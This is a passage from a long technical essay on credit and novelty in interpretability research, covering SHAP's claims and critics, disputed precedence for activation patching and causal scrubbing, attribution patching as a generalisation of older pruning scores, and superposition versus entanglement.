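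LIME's failure is easy to see in the two-feature example. Suppose it gives weight 1 to the version with both features, 1/2 to each version with one and 1/4 to the version with none. The best linear fit then has φ₁ ≈ 23.3, φ₂ ≈ 33.3 and φ₀ ≈ −8.9, which add up to 47.8 instead of 50. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the same regression return Shapley values. A version with *k* of *M* features present gets the weight

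(*M* − 1) / [ (*M* choose *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*) ].

This weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *M*, so the fit has to match 0 and 50 exactly. Each one-feature version gets weight 1/2. The fit therefore uses the two numbers that add up to 50 and come closest to 10 and 20, which are 20 and 30.

This estimator, Kernel SHAP, is the paper's clearest case of method novelty, though it turned out to be a rediscovery. In a footnote, Lundberg and Lee report that while preparing the manuscript they found an equivalent formulation from 1988 in econometrics. They also compared Kernel SHAP with the older sampling method on two decision trees, and it reached the same accuracy with fewer runs of the model.

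In their small user study, Lundberg and Lee asked people online to divide credit in two short stories and compared the most common answers with each method's values. In the first story, which 52 people answered, three men earn $1 for each question the best scorer among them gets right. They get five, four and none right, so they earn $5, which the Shapley value divides into $3, $2 and $0. In the second, which 30 people answered, a sickness score is 5 when only one of two symptoms is present and 2 when both are. SHAP's values matched people's answers much more closely than LIME's or DeepLIFT's did. Two stories are too few to show that this holds in general, and an explanation can match people's intuitions without being faithful to the model.

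The authors also released the Python library shap, which *midr* (2025), a paper on a competing package, calls the most widely recognised implementation of the method.

Lundberg and Lee acknowledged the earlier work they built on. Their workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), presents the work as an extension of Štrumbelj's method, and they thank both Štrumbelj and Zick for feedback in the 2017 paper. They do seem to misdescribe one earlier paper. They credit Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) with comparing the predictions of retrained models on a single input, but Kumar and colleagues describe that paper as dividing up a model's fit to a whole data set. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used retraining for single predictions in 2009.

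### What the reviewers called new

NeurIPS (2017) published the paper's three reviews, all of which praise its use of Shapley values as new, although this was the part with the clearest precedents. The first reviewer calls it "an excellent insight" that Shapley values can be adapted to explaining models. The second finds it "very novel" to use the Shapley value at all. The third, under originality, credits the authors with pointing out that the Shapley value is the proper way to distribute contributions. None of the three discusses Štrumbelj and Kononenko or Datta and colleagues as earlier work, although the paper describes both methods.

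The first reviewer also gave two better reasons for accepting the paper. Kernel SHAP's estimates varied much less than those of the older sampling method, and DeepLIFT's developers had already used an early version of the paper to justify changes to their method. The second reason is good evidence of conceptual novelty.

The same reviewer disputed the claim that SHAP explanations are superior, and suspected that the two stories had been chosen to favour SHAP. The reviewer's counterexample was a unit in an image network that outputs zero because the image doesn't match its pattern. A person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may give positive credit to some pixels and negative credit to others. The reviewer also found an incorrect algorithm for one variant and an incomplete proof for Kernel SHAP, and later wrote that the authors had fixed both problems. No reviewer asked how to choose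 the value function.

### One model, many Shapley values

The theorem applies "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, once someone has chosen *v*. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared researchers' choices of *v* and found that they give very different results for the same model, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

One of their examples is a model that outputs *y*² and ignores its other input, *x*. In almost all the data, *x* is 1 and *y* is 1 or 2, equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case, both are 5 and the output is 25. SHAP's definition uses the expected output given *x* = 5, which is 25 because only the rare case has *x* = 5. The expected output given *y* = 5 is also 25, so the two inputs split the increase from 2.5 equally and each gets 11.25. An auditor could wrongly conclude from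 such a result that a lender's model uses an applicant's sex.

The earlier methods would have given *x* no credit. Datta and colleagues had designed theirs for this situation. Their example is a moving company whose hiring model considers the ability to lift heavy weights, which is correlated with gender. They deliberately broke the correlation so that gender would have no influence if the model did not use it. SHAP's definition restored the correlation, but its main algorithm, Kernel SHAP, removes it again. Kumar and colleagues show that Kernel SHAP fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, so it estimates a different quantity from the one in the definition.

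Kumar and colleagues argue that both choices cause problems. Filling in features independently produces impossible inputs, such as one whose third feature should be the product of the first two but isn't. The explanation then depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, and other researchers have used this to build discriminatory models that look fair under Kernel SHAP. Respecting the correlations makes the explanation depend on which features are listed. Adding an exact copy of the second feature to the two-feature example raises the first feature's share from 20 to 23.3 and gives the second feature and its copy 13.3 each, although the model's predictions don't change.

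Sundararajan and Najmi also found a mistake in the theorem itself. The theorem is false without Young's symmetry condition, which Lundberg and Lee had dropped as redundant. Suppose a rule always adds the first feature first and so gives the two features 10 and 40. These shares add up to 50, an absent feature would get 0, and a feature that contributes more never gets less. The rule therefore meets all three of the theorem's conditions, but it isn't the Shapley value. Restoring symmetry repairs the theorem, and Datta and colleagues had included that condition in 2016.

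### What an attribution can't tell its user

Kumar and colleagues give a one-input model, *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has mean 0 and variance 1. At *x* = 1 the model's output is 2, and its average output is 0, so the Shapley value of *x* is 2. Any change to *x* would lower the output, which is already at its maximum, even though the positive Shapley value might suggest raising *x* further.

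Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized this kind of example in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference input. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no test that uses only such an attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing when predicting whether raising a feature will raise or lower the output.

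The proof idea is simple for a model with one feature. Completeness requires the attribution to equal *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f*. Changing the model far from *x*, while leaving it unchanged near *x*, shifts the average and can give the attribution any value. A model that rises at *x* and a model that falls there can therefore have the same attribution.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard data sets to see whether the methods did better in practice. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were still close to guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images. To answer a specific question about what would change the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. SHAP computes how to divide up the gap between a prediction and the average. Their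 result shows that many users want to know something else, not that SHAP gets this division wrong.

Another criticism is based on logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a feature as irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. It gives examples of functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading cases exist for true-or-false functions with any number of inputs.

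### Whether the shared frame helped its critics

Shapley values have remained in use despite these criticisms. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls them the de facto standard for explanation and offers a new way to estimate them. Even some of the harshest critics want to keep them. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose a new definition of SHAP scores to remove the logical flaws. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a new value function and ways to compute the "corrected" scores.

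Researchers now tend to treat the value function *v* as a choice they must state. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each way of filling in absent features. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's exact Shapley values, calls the definition of *v* a central question and states which one it uses. The missing symmetry condition has received less attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the unification leaves *v* open, but restates the theorem with the same three conditions that Sundararajan and Najmi showed to be insufficient.

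The shared definition made some of the weaknesses easier to find. Kumar and colleagues could sort eight methods by the value function each one defines and the one it actually estimates, which makes the mismatch in Kernel SHAP obvious. Because the claim of uniqueness was exact, Sundararajan and Najmi could refute it with a three-feature counterexample. It would be hard to refute a claim that an explanation is intuitive in the same way.

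The frame was less useful for the impossibility theorem, where the property that matters is completeness. The theorem does not cover LIME, which is one of the six unified methods but isn't complete, and it does cover Integrated Gradients, which was not one of the six. Completeness is nearly the same as local accuracy, which Lundberg and Lee had offered as a reason to correct LIME.

The need to choose a value function was also apparent before SHAP. Datta and colleagues had listed the distribution of replacement values among the things a user must decide, along with the quantity to explain and the way to combine effects, so a critic could have started from there in 2016. The SHAP paper built one choice into its definition and called the result unique, and Sundararajan and Najmi set out to test that claim. SHAP's popularity could also explain the criticism, since researchers look hardest for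 faults in widely used tools.

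## Two research communities and the credit for activation patching

Lundberg and Lee cited their predecessors and thanked two of them. Novelty is harder to judge when researchers don't cite older work, whether or not they knew about it. In research on language models, many disputes over such omissions have been between two communities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (MI) mostly came to the subject through the Circuits programme or AI safety. Researchers in NLP interpretability (NLPI) came from natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and tend to publish at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

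Both communities use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run to see how the output changes. Two groups applied it to neural networks in 2020, but a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the two communities came to work on the same problems separately. The account is well informed, but Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLPI side, and their own papers from 2019 are among the earlier work they describe. They thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two leading MI researchers, for discussion and feedback.

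### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe find that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. Suppose an NLPI researcher in 2017 trained a probe to find parts of speech in the activations of a translation model. Whether this was mechanistic depends on the definition:

| Meaning | What counts | The 2017 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, leading from input to output | No, because a probe only detects a correlation |
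| Broad technical | Any research on a model's activations or weights | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the MI community | No |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Yes |

The narrow technical meaning is the most informative, but much of the MI community's own work doesn't fit it. For example, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) classifies sparse autoencoders as correlational. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude induction heads, one of the best-known MI discoveries, because they explain only part of the path.

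In the narrow cultural sense, whether a paper counts as mechanistic depends on who wrote it, not what it did. Saphra and Wiegreffe apply this sense by asking how the lead authors entered the field. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field similarly described MI as something that "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. The guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper it credited with the technique. A researcher who uses "mechanistic" this way can easily overlook an older paper that used the same method, because the paper doesn't seem to belong to the same field.

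### From image models to language models

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies focused on what neural networks had learned about language. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability and analysis in 2020.

Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, in work on image models. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, and researchers increasingly doubted that they were reliable. Olah has since confirmed that he meant the term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new within computer vision.

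They also argue that machine-learning researchers at the time paid far more attention to vision than to language. They cite Saphra's count of papers at ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference. Over three times as many papers cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. The count covers all of ICML, so it shows which neighbouring field machine-learning researchers read most, but not what Olah's group had read.

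The Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, after several of them moved to Anthropic. Unlike in vision, a community was already relating the behavior of these models to their neurons, attention heads and layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MI's goals and methods as a direct continuation of that work, although MI researchers mostly didn't present them that way.

The two groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023, MI researchers shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed publication altogether because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. MI researchers could take NLPI researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, but many NLPI researchers didn't know the discussions existed.

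Newcomers then learned a shortened history of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that popular MI guides and tutorials often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Two of their three examples are a guide by Nanda and a podcast interview with him. Three examples are too few to show how common the practice was, but one widely read guide can shape what many newcomers read.

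### The complaints and the replies

NLPI researchers began to complain publicly when MI researchers started publishing at academic conferences. In 2023, Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon complained that some people studying language models didn't engage meaningfully with ACL papers. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, made a similar complaint about a 2023 paper on controlling models through their activations. A later section discusses that paper.

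These posts are good evidence that people were frustrated, but most are weak evidence about any particular paper. Andreas's joke, for example, doesn't name an earlier study. Yoav Artzi's complaint is easier to check because it compares a newer result with a specific example in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. Even so, Artzi called the ability only "likely not new" and thought newer models probably had more of it.

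Saphra and Wiegreffe give much more detail, pairing older and newer work on attention, individual neurons, probes and the geometry of activations. They also list problems that NLPI researchers had already run into. For example, badly designed probing experiments sometimes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained model's representations, a warning that someone who started reading in 2021 could easily miss.

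Most of these pairs show that an older paper was relevant, not that a newer one repeated it. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge some of the differences. Earlier researchers had described single attention heads that behaved predictably, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. MI researchers were also more likely to test their claims about attention by intervening on the model.

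In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) summarise the MI side's main reply as a claim that detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. In a forum discussion before MI work moved to conferences, one MI researcher said that academic interpretability had rarely seemed useful because much of it judged explanations by whether people found them helpful, and some of it concentrated on abstractions such as syntax trees without showing what happened inside the model. The researcher had not read widely in the literature and admitted that prejudice could also explain this opinion.

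This reply is stronger against some studies than others. User ratings, such as those in the SHAP user study, don't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model. But by 2020 NLPI researchers had also changed neurons and measured the effects, which is the kind of evidence MI researchers wanted.

At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded the narrower point that MI researchers' new interest in peer-reviewed conferences had not extended to the NLP venues that specialise in interpretability. ACL's restrictions on preprints, which it has since lifted, had discouraged some MI researchers. In their slides for a talk on the paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe still say that MI researchers rarely attend these venues despite invitations.

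### What citation counts can tell us

Several studies have measured what NLP and machine-learning researchers cite. They provide useful background, but none of them counts citations between MI and NLPI.

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) analysed about 71,500 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research. About 62% of the work these papers cited came from the previous five years. The share of citations to papers at least ten years old peaked at about 30% in 2014 and fell to about 17.5% in 2021.

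Reference lists also grew by about 42% over the same period, so authors didn't drop almost half of their older references. If a typical paper in 2014 had 20 references, including 6 old ones, a typical paper in 2021 would have about 28, including 5 old ones. On this rough calculation, authors cited slightly fewer old papers and many more new ones.

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared the age of citations in NLP and other fields. Citations in NLP were on average 9.44 years old, the lowest average of any field in the study, compared with 11.61 in linguistics and 14.90 in history. However, medicine, engineering and machine learning were all within 0.2 years of NLP. Citation of older work had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning.

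Nguyen and Eger suggested in 2024 that fields cite newer papers because the fields are growing, and they found no bias toward newer papers in mathematics or physics. Wahle and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers and still found a fall of 10.4% in NLP. The results also depend on which papers count as NLP. Singh and colleagues used the ACL Anthology instead of a database that labels papers by field, and found an average citation age of only about 6 years.

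These studies provide little evidence about the dispute between MI and NLPI, because the neglected work was too recent. An MI paper from 2023 could cite no probing studies from 2017 to 2020 without lowering its share of citations to work at least ten years old, and leaving them out might even raise that share.

We do have evidence that interpretability research was well known within NLP. For *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at ACL and EMNLP, another leading NLP conference, between 2018 and 2023. Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside that subfield. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, and 60% of those who didn't work on interpretability said it gave them research ideas.

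A classifier assigned most of the papers to subfields. In two checks, it was 78% and 88% accurate at judging whether a paper belonged to interpretability. The category is also broad, since it includes studies of models' behavior as well as their internals. Still, MI researchers could have found this literature by asking almost anyone in NLP. We can't infer from its influence within NLP whether it influenced MI.

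The closest recent count compares whole fields. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined citations among NLP, computer vision and NeurIPS papers, using NeurIPS to represent machine learning. In 2022–2024, NeurIPS papers cited NLP papers at 0.38 times the rate expected if references were chosen at random from the collection, vision papers at 0.65 times the expected rate, and other NeurIPS papers at 2.26 times. This fits the idea that machine-learning researchers overlooked NLP, but the low rate could also reflect differences in topic, since researchers writing a NeurIPS paper on optimisation have no reason to cite work on parsing.

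A direct count would be difficult because someone would first have to decide which papers belong to each community. Saphra and Wiegreffe decide this from the authors' backgrounds, which a citation database doesn't record. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had trouble even listing MI papers, because some relevant authors don't use the term and many results appeared only on blogs and forums.

Even a good count would not answer the most important question, because an expert has to judge which older papers were good and relevant enough to cite. Singh and colleagues give this as the reason nobody can measure citation amnesia directly. Experts have to make that judgment one method at a time.

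### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching can show whether a model uses the information in an activation, which a probe can't show. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to know which components carry the information about the city.

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and record a measure of its answer. Here the measure is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", which comes to 4.
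2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and save its activations. The same measure is now −5, because the model prefers "Rome".
3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, replace its activation with the one saved from the Colosseum run. Let the rest of the model continue as usual.
4. Record the measure again. If it has fallen from 4 to −2, this component's activation was enough to make the model prefer "Rome". If it has only fallen to 3.9, the component had little effect on the choice between the cities.

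The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for other components. Because they replace only one activation each time, any change in the output must result from that replacement.

The choice of the second prompt affects which components patching reveals. The two prompts above share most of their words but differ in the monument, so patching shows which components carry information about the monument. It won't reveal components that do the same thing for both prompts, such as those that signal that a city should come next.

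### Mediation, interchange interventions and ROME

In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues used this procedure to study gender bias in language models, such as whether a model chooses "he" or "she" after a sentence about a nurse. They described it as causal mediation analysis, an older approach from statistics for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a medicine might help patients partly by improving their sleep. In a neural network, the prompt is the cause, the output is the effect, and the component is the intermediate step, or mediator.

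Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect of a mediator *z* as

IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂)),

where *x* is the prompt, *m* is the measure of the output, *z*₁ is the component's normal activation and *z*₂ is its replacement. The word "do" means that the researcher sets the value by force. In the example above, the indirect effect is 4 − (−2) = 6. The formula is exactly steps 1 to 4 in different notation.

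Atticus Geiger and colleagues used the same replacement in 2020 under the name "interchange intervention". According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they wanted to explain how models handle negation when judging whether one sentence follows from another. They asked whether the model followed a particular algorithm, which is a different question from how much a component matters.

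As a simplified example, suppose a researcher asks a model whether "Ann did not tango" follows from "Ann did not dance", and it correctly answers yes. The researcher suspects that the model first determines which verb is broader and then accounts for the negation. The researcher also asks whether "Bob did dance" follows from "Bob did tango", and the model again answers yes.

The researcher then takes the activation that supposedly stores the verb comparison in the Bob run and copies it into the Ann run. If the suspicion is right, the model should process the Ann question as if the first verb were narrower than the second, with the negation unchanged. "Ann did not dance" does not follow from "Ann did not tango", so the answer should change to no. This would be strong evidence for the suspected algorithm, because the model answered yes to both original questions.

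Geiger and colleagues later developed this into a theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple algorithm accurately summarizes a more complicated network. Both 2020 papers replaced activations in the same way, but Vig and colleagues used the results to measure the size of an effect, while Geiger and colleagues used them to test whether a proposed algorithm predicted the effect.

The paper that Nanda's guide credited, usually known as ROME, came out in 2022. Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to find where a language model stores facts, then edited the model to change those facts. They ran the model with noise added to the name of the subject, and restored normal activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. This was the same operation as in the example above, with the replacement made in the opposite direction.

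Saphra and Wiegreffe correct the attribution in a footnote, crediting Vig and Geiger with first applying the technique to neural networks. They are right about the order of the three papers. Belinkov co-authored both Vig's paper and the ROME paper, which suggests that a lack of contact between the two communities can't be the only explanation for the error. Many MI readers first came across the technique in the ROME paper.

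Even 2020 is a debatable starting date. Mueller and colleagues describe research from 2017 to 2019 in which people forced neurons on or off, or used a probe to change a network's activations. They note that a replacement activation can be taken from another prompt, averaged over many prompts, or set to zero. Anyone who counts zero as a replacement will date patching earlier than someone who requires a second prompt, but the 2022 date is wrong under either definition.

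### Causal scrubbing and a forgotten citation

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* presents a way to measure how well a proposed explanation accounts for a model's behavior. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first published the method on the Alignment Forum in 2022. According to Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* series, an explanation implies that some activations can be replaced without affecting the model's behavior, so a researcher can test the explanation by replacing them and checking whether the behavior changes.

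Causal scrubbing is clearly similar to Geiger's method, and in early 2023 a forum reader asked why safety researchers had not engaged with that work. One of the causal scrubbing authors replied that they had been quite familiar with it before writing their post and thought it differed in important ways. The author added that they seemed to have forgotten to cite it and hoped to do so in a forthcoming paper.

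This was therefore not a rediscovery. The authors had heard of Geiger, although a reader could reasonably have concluded from the post alone that they had not.

We can use the Ann example to check whether the methods differ in an important way. Geiger's method can copy in a different comparison of the verbs and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing only makes replacements that should leave the explanation's values unchanged. For example, it could use an activation recorded when the model is asked whether "Carl did move" implies "Carl did run". The first verb is broader than the second, as it is for Ann, so the model should still answer yes about Ann, even though the correct answer about Carl is no.

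Both methods replace an activation with one from another input, which Redwood calls a "resampling ablation" and Geiger an "interchange intervention". At this level, the two names are a jangle. The complete tests differ in three ways that can change the verdict on an explanation:

- **Vague explanations:** Suppose someone claims that every activation matters and that all the information in it matters. Causal scrubbing then has nothing it is allowed to replace, so the explanation passes automatically. Geiger's method can reject it.
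- **Separate paths:** Causal scrubbing can give the same component different activations depending on which later component reads them. It can therefore test the claim that a component matters only through one particular path, and it rejects some explanations that Geiger's method accepts.
- **Averages:** Causal scrubbing compares the model's average result before and after the replacements, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Geiger's method checks each input separately.

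A researcher working on a third method at first thought the two approaches were different implementations of the same idea. After comparing them more closely, the researcher thought the differences were larger, and showed with colleagues that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects. The causal scrubbing paper correctly described its method as different, but it still should have cited Geiger, because readers needed to know about both methods to find out where each one fails.

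Researchers in the older line of work have since adopted the newer community's name. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents its theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that NLPI researchers increasingly use the label to join a conversation that attracts students and funding.

### Attribution patching and older pruning scores

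Activation patching is slow because every component needs its own run. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each has 1,024 heads, so testing them all on one pair of prompts takes 1,024 patched runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in a 2023 post, estimates all the effects at once.

It relies on the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as an activation changes. Let *m*(*a*) be the measure of the output when a component's activation is *a*. Replacing *a* with *a*′ changes the measure by *m*(*a*′) − *m*(*a*). For a small change, a curve is close to the straight line that touches it at *a*, so

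*m*(*a*′) − *m*(*a*) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × *m*′(*a*),

where *m*′(*a*) is the gradient. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, from introductory calculus. Suppose the activation is 1 in the normal run and 3 in the other run, and the gradient is 0.4. The change in activation is 2, so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. For an activation with many entries, the researcher multiplies each entry's change by its own gradient and adds up the results.

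Three passes replace more than a thousand. One normal run on each of the two prompts provides all the activations, and one backward pass, as used in training, provides all the gradients.

The estimate can be wrong if the curve bends. If *m*(*a*) = 0.6*a* − 0.1*a*², the gradient at 1 is still 0.4, but the measure only rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the real effect is 0.4, half the estimate. Researchers can reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between 1 and 3, as Integrated Gradients does. The average gradient here is 0.2, and 2 × 0.2 gives the correct answer. In 2024, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this older idea to the search for circuits.

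Engineers had used almost the same calculation for decades to prune neural networks, which means removing parts that contribute little. Removing a component is the same as replacing its activation with zero. Setting *a*′ = 0 in the approximation gives

*m*(0) − *m*(*a*) ≈ −*a* × *m*′(*a*).

In the example, the estimated effect of removing the component is −1 × 0.4 = −0.4. If *m* is the model's error on its training task, the size of this number is the pruning score that Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues published in 2017. In 1988, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky had already used a derivative to estimate the effect of removing a unit. They multiplied the unit's activation by a coefficient, with 1 leaving it unchanged and 0 switching it off. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the coefficient at 1 is *a* × *m*′(*a*), so the estimated effect of lowering the coefficient from 1 to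 0 is the same.

Pruning scores are therefore a special case of attribution patching. The survey by Sharkey and colleagues, who include Nanda, cites both pruning papers and Nanda's post, so it has no citation gap here.

Attribution patching, the more general version, can locate information that differs between two prompts, which pruning scores can't. Suppose a component has an activation of 1 for both the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and a gradient of 0.4. Its pruning score is 0.4, which correctly indicates that removing it would affect the output. Its attribution patching score is (1 − 1) × 0.4 = 0, because it carries no information about which monument the prompt mentions. The pruning score is useful for making the model smaller, but finding where the model represents the monument requires the attribution patching score. Attribution patching also keeps the sign of the effect, so it can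 distinguish components that favor "Paris" from those that favor "Rome".

The formula already existed, but using a second prompt let researchers use little compute to search for the components behind a specific behavior. Attribution patching also brought MI back to the kind of method Olah had wanted to distinguish it from. Many saliency maps use the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, and attribution patching applies the same kind of calculation to activations inside the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that MI researchers now treat gradient-based attribution as one of their own tools.

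In 2024, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy reported that attribution patching worked better than automated circuit discovery, a slower method that searches for important connections by patching them one at a time. This was a new finding about an old approximation. They published it at BlackboxNLP, the NLPI workshop that MI researchers had been slow to attend, and Belinkov co-edited the proceedings. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) cites that paper alongside a 2025 benchmark for MI methods, whose authors include Geiger, Wiegreffe and Belinkov.

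## Superposition and the older research on entangled representations

Ideas are harder to compare than procedures such as activation patching, where a reader can compare two versions line by line. In early 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued in a forum post that the MI community had renamed an existing idea. He wrote that its members had done a lot of work on "polysemanticity" and "superposition", while researchers elsewhere in deep learning studied the same problem under the name "entanglement".

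A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A famous example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons exist because a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. Because of this hypothesis, many mechanistic interpretability researchers stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders instead. In October 2026, one of the people who had found the original evidence for the hypothesis announced that he and his colleagues had misread that evidence.

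### Casper's precursors

Casper lists three main pieces of earlier work. In 1989 Simon Thorpe studied "distributed coding", in which a group of neurons can represent more things than it has members. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote about entangled representations, which Casper believes was the term's first use in deep learning. By 2022 there was enough research on the subject to fill a survey. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their vectors as being in "superposition". Chris Olah and colleagues then used "polysemantic" and "superposition" for neurons in 2020. Casper found one mention of the entanglement literature in their article, without a citation, though he thought they knew about that literature.

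Arora's work is the closest of the three. Researchers usually cite Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) for the concept, but in that paper Elhage, Hume and colleagues name Arora's work as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. Arora studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, and Arora suggested that its vector is the sum of one vector for each meaning. Arora extended this to a large set of "atoms of discourse", only a few of which make up each word's vector. So the name and most of the idea were in print by 2016, for word vectors.

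Thorpe's work comes from neuroscience. He illustrated several ways in which neurons that are either on or off could represent 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colors.

| Thorpe's name for the code | Neurons | How it represents a red triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron stands for "red triangle" |
| Semi-local | 8 | One neuron stands for "red" and another for "triangle" |
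| Highly distributed | 4 | A pattern across all four neurons, as four binary digits can number 16 items |

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that these codes differ in two separate ways, although people often place them on a single scale from local to distributed. The eight-neuron code uses composition, because it builds an object out of independent features. The four-neuron code uses superposition, because it represents more items than it has neurons, and as a result it cannot represent two objects at once. Thorpe's fourth example, the semi-distributed code, mixes both. Casper's description of Thorpe is therefore accurate for two of the four codes. Olah does not claim the distinction is new, says that someone in neuroscience may well have drawn it already, and asks readers for references.

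Casper's preferred word comes from Bengio and colleagues, whose work is the precursor least related to superposition. In the sentence that Elhage and colleagues quote, Bengio and colleagues want representations to "disentangle the factors of variation", meaning the separate causes that explain the data, such as an object's rotation and the lighting. The sentence sets a goal for learning and mentions neither a shortage of dimensions nor neurons that respond to unrelated features.

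### Mixed neurons and crowded dimensions

A small example shows how the two problems differ. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to record an object's size and brightness. The first neuron computes size plus brightness, and the second computes size minus brightness. Each neuron responds to two unrelated properties, so an MI researcher would call the neurons polysemantic, and a disentanglement researcher would call the representation entangled.

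A change of axes still recovers both properties exactly. If the size is 3 and the brightness is 1, the neurons' activations are 4 and 2. Half their sum gives the size, 3, and half their difference gives the brightness, 1. This example does not involve superposition, because it has only two features in two dimensions.

Now suppose the layer also has to record the object's temperature. No choice of axes can extract three independent numbers from two. The layer must either drop a property or let the three overlap and accept some errors. Letting them overlap is superposition, which the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions.

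Casper is therefore about half right to equate these concepts. "Polysemantic" and "entangled" are close to what psychologists call a jangle, two names for the same observation. Superposition is one proposed cause of what they describe, and the first example shows that there are others.

The two lines of research also have different goals. Disentanglement researchers have mostly trained models that generate images and tried to make each coordinate of the model's internal code match one of a few known factors. By default the coordinates have no particular meaning, so the task is to give them one. Elhage and colleagues point out that many neurons in ordinary networks already respond cleanly to one thing, so the polysemantic ones look like an anomaly to explain. They also suggest that superposition may be part of why disentanglement is so hard. If thousands of rare features matter together, a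 code with only a few coordinates can't give each feature its own.

### Three features in two dimensions

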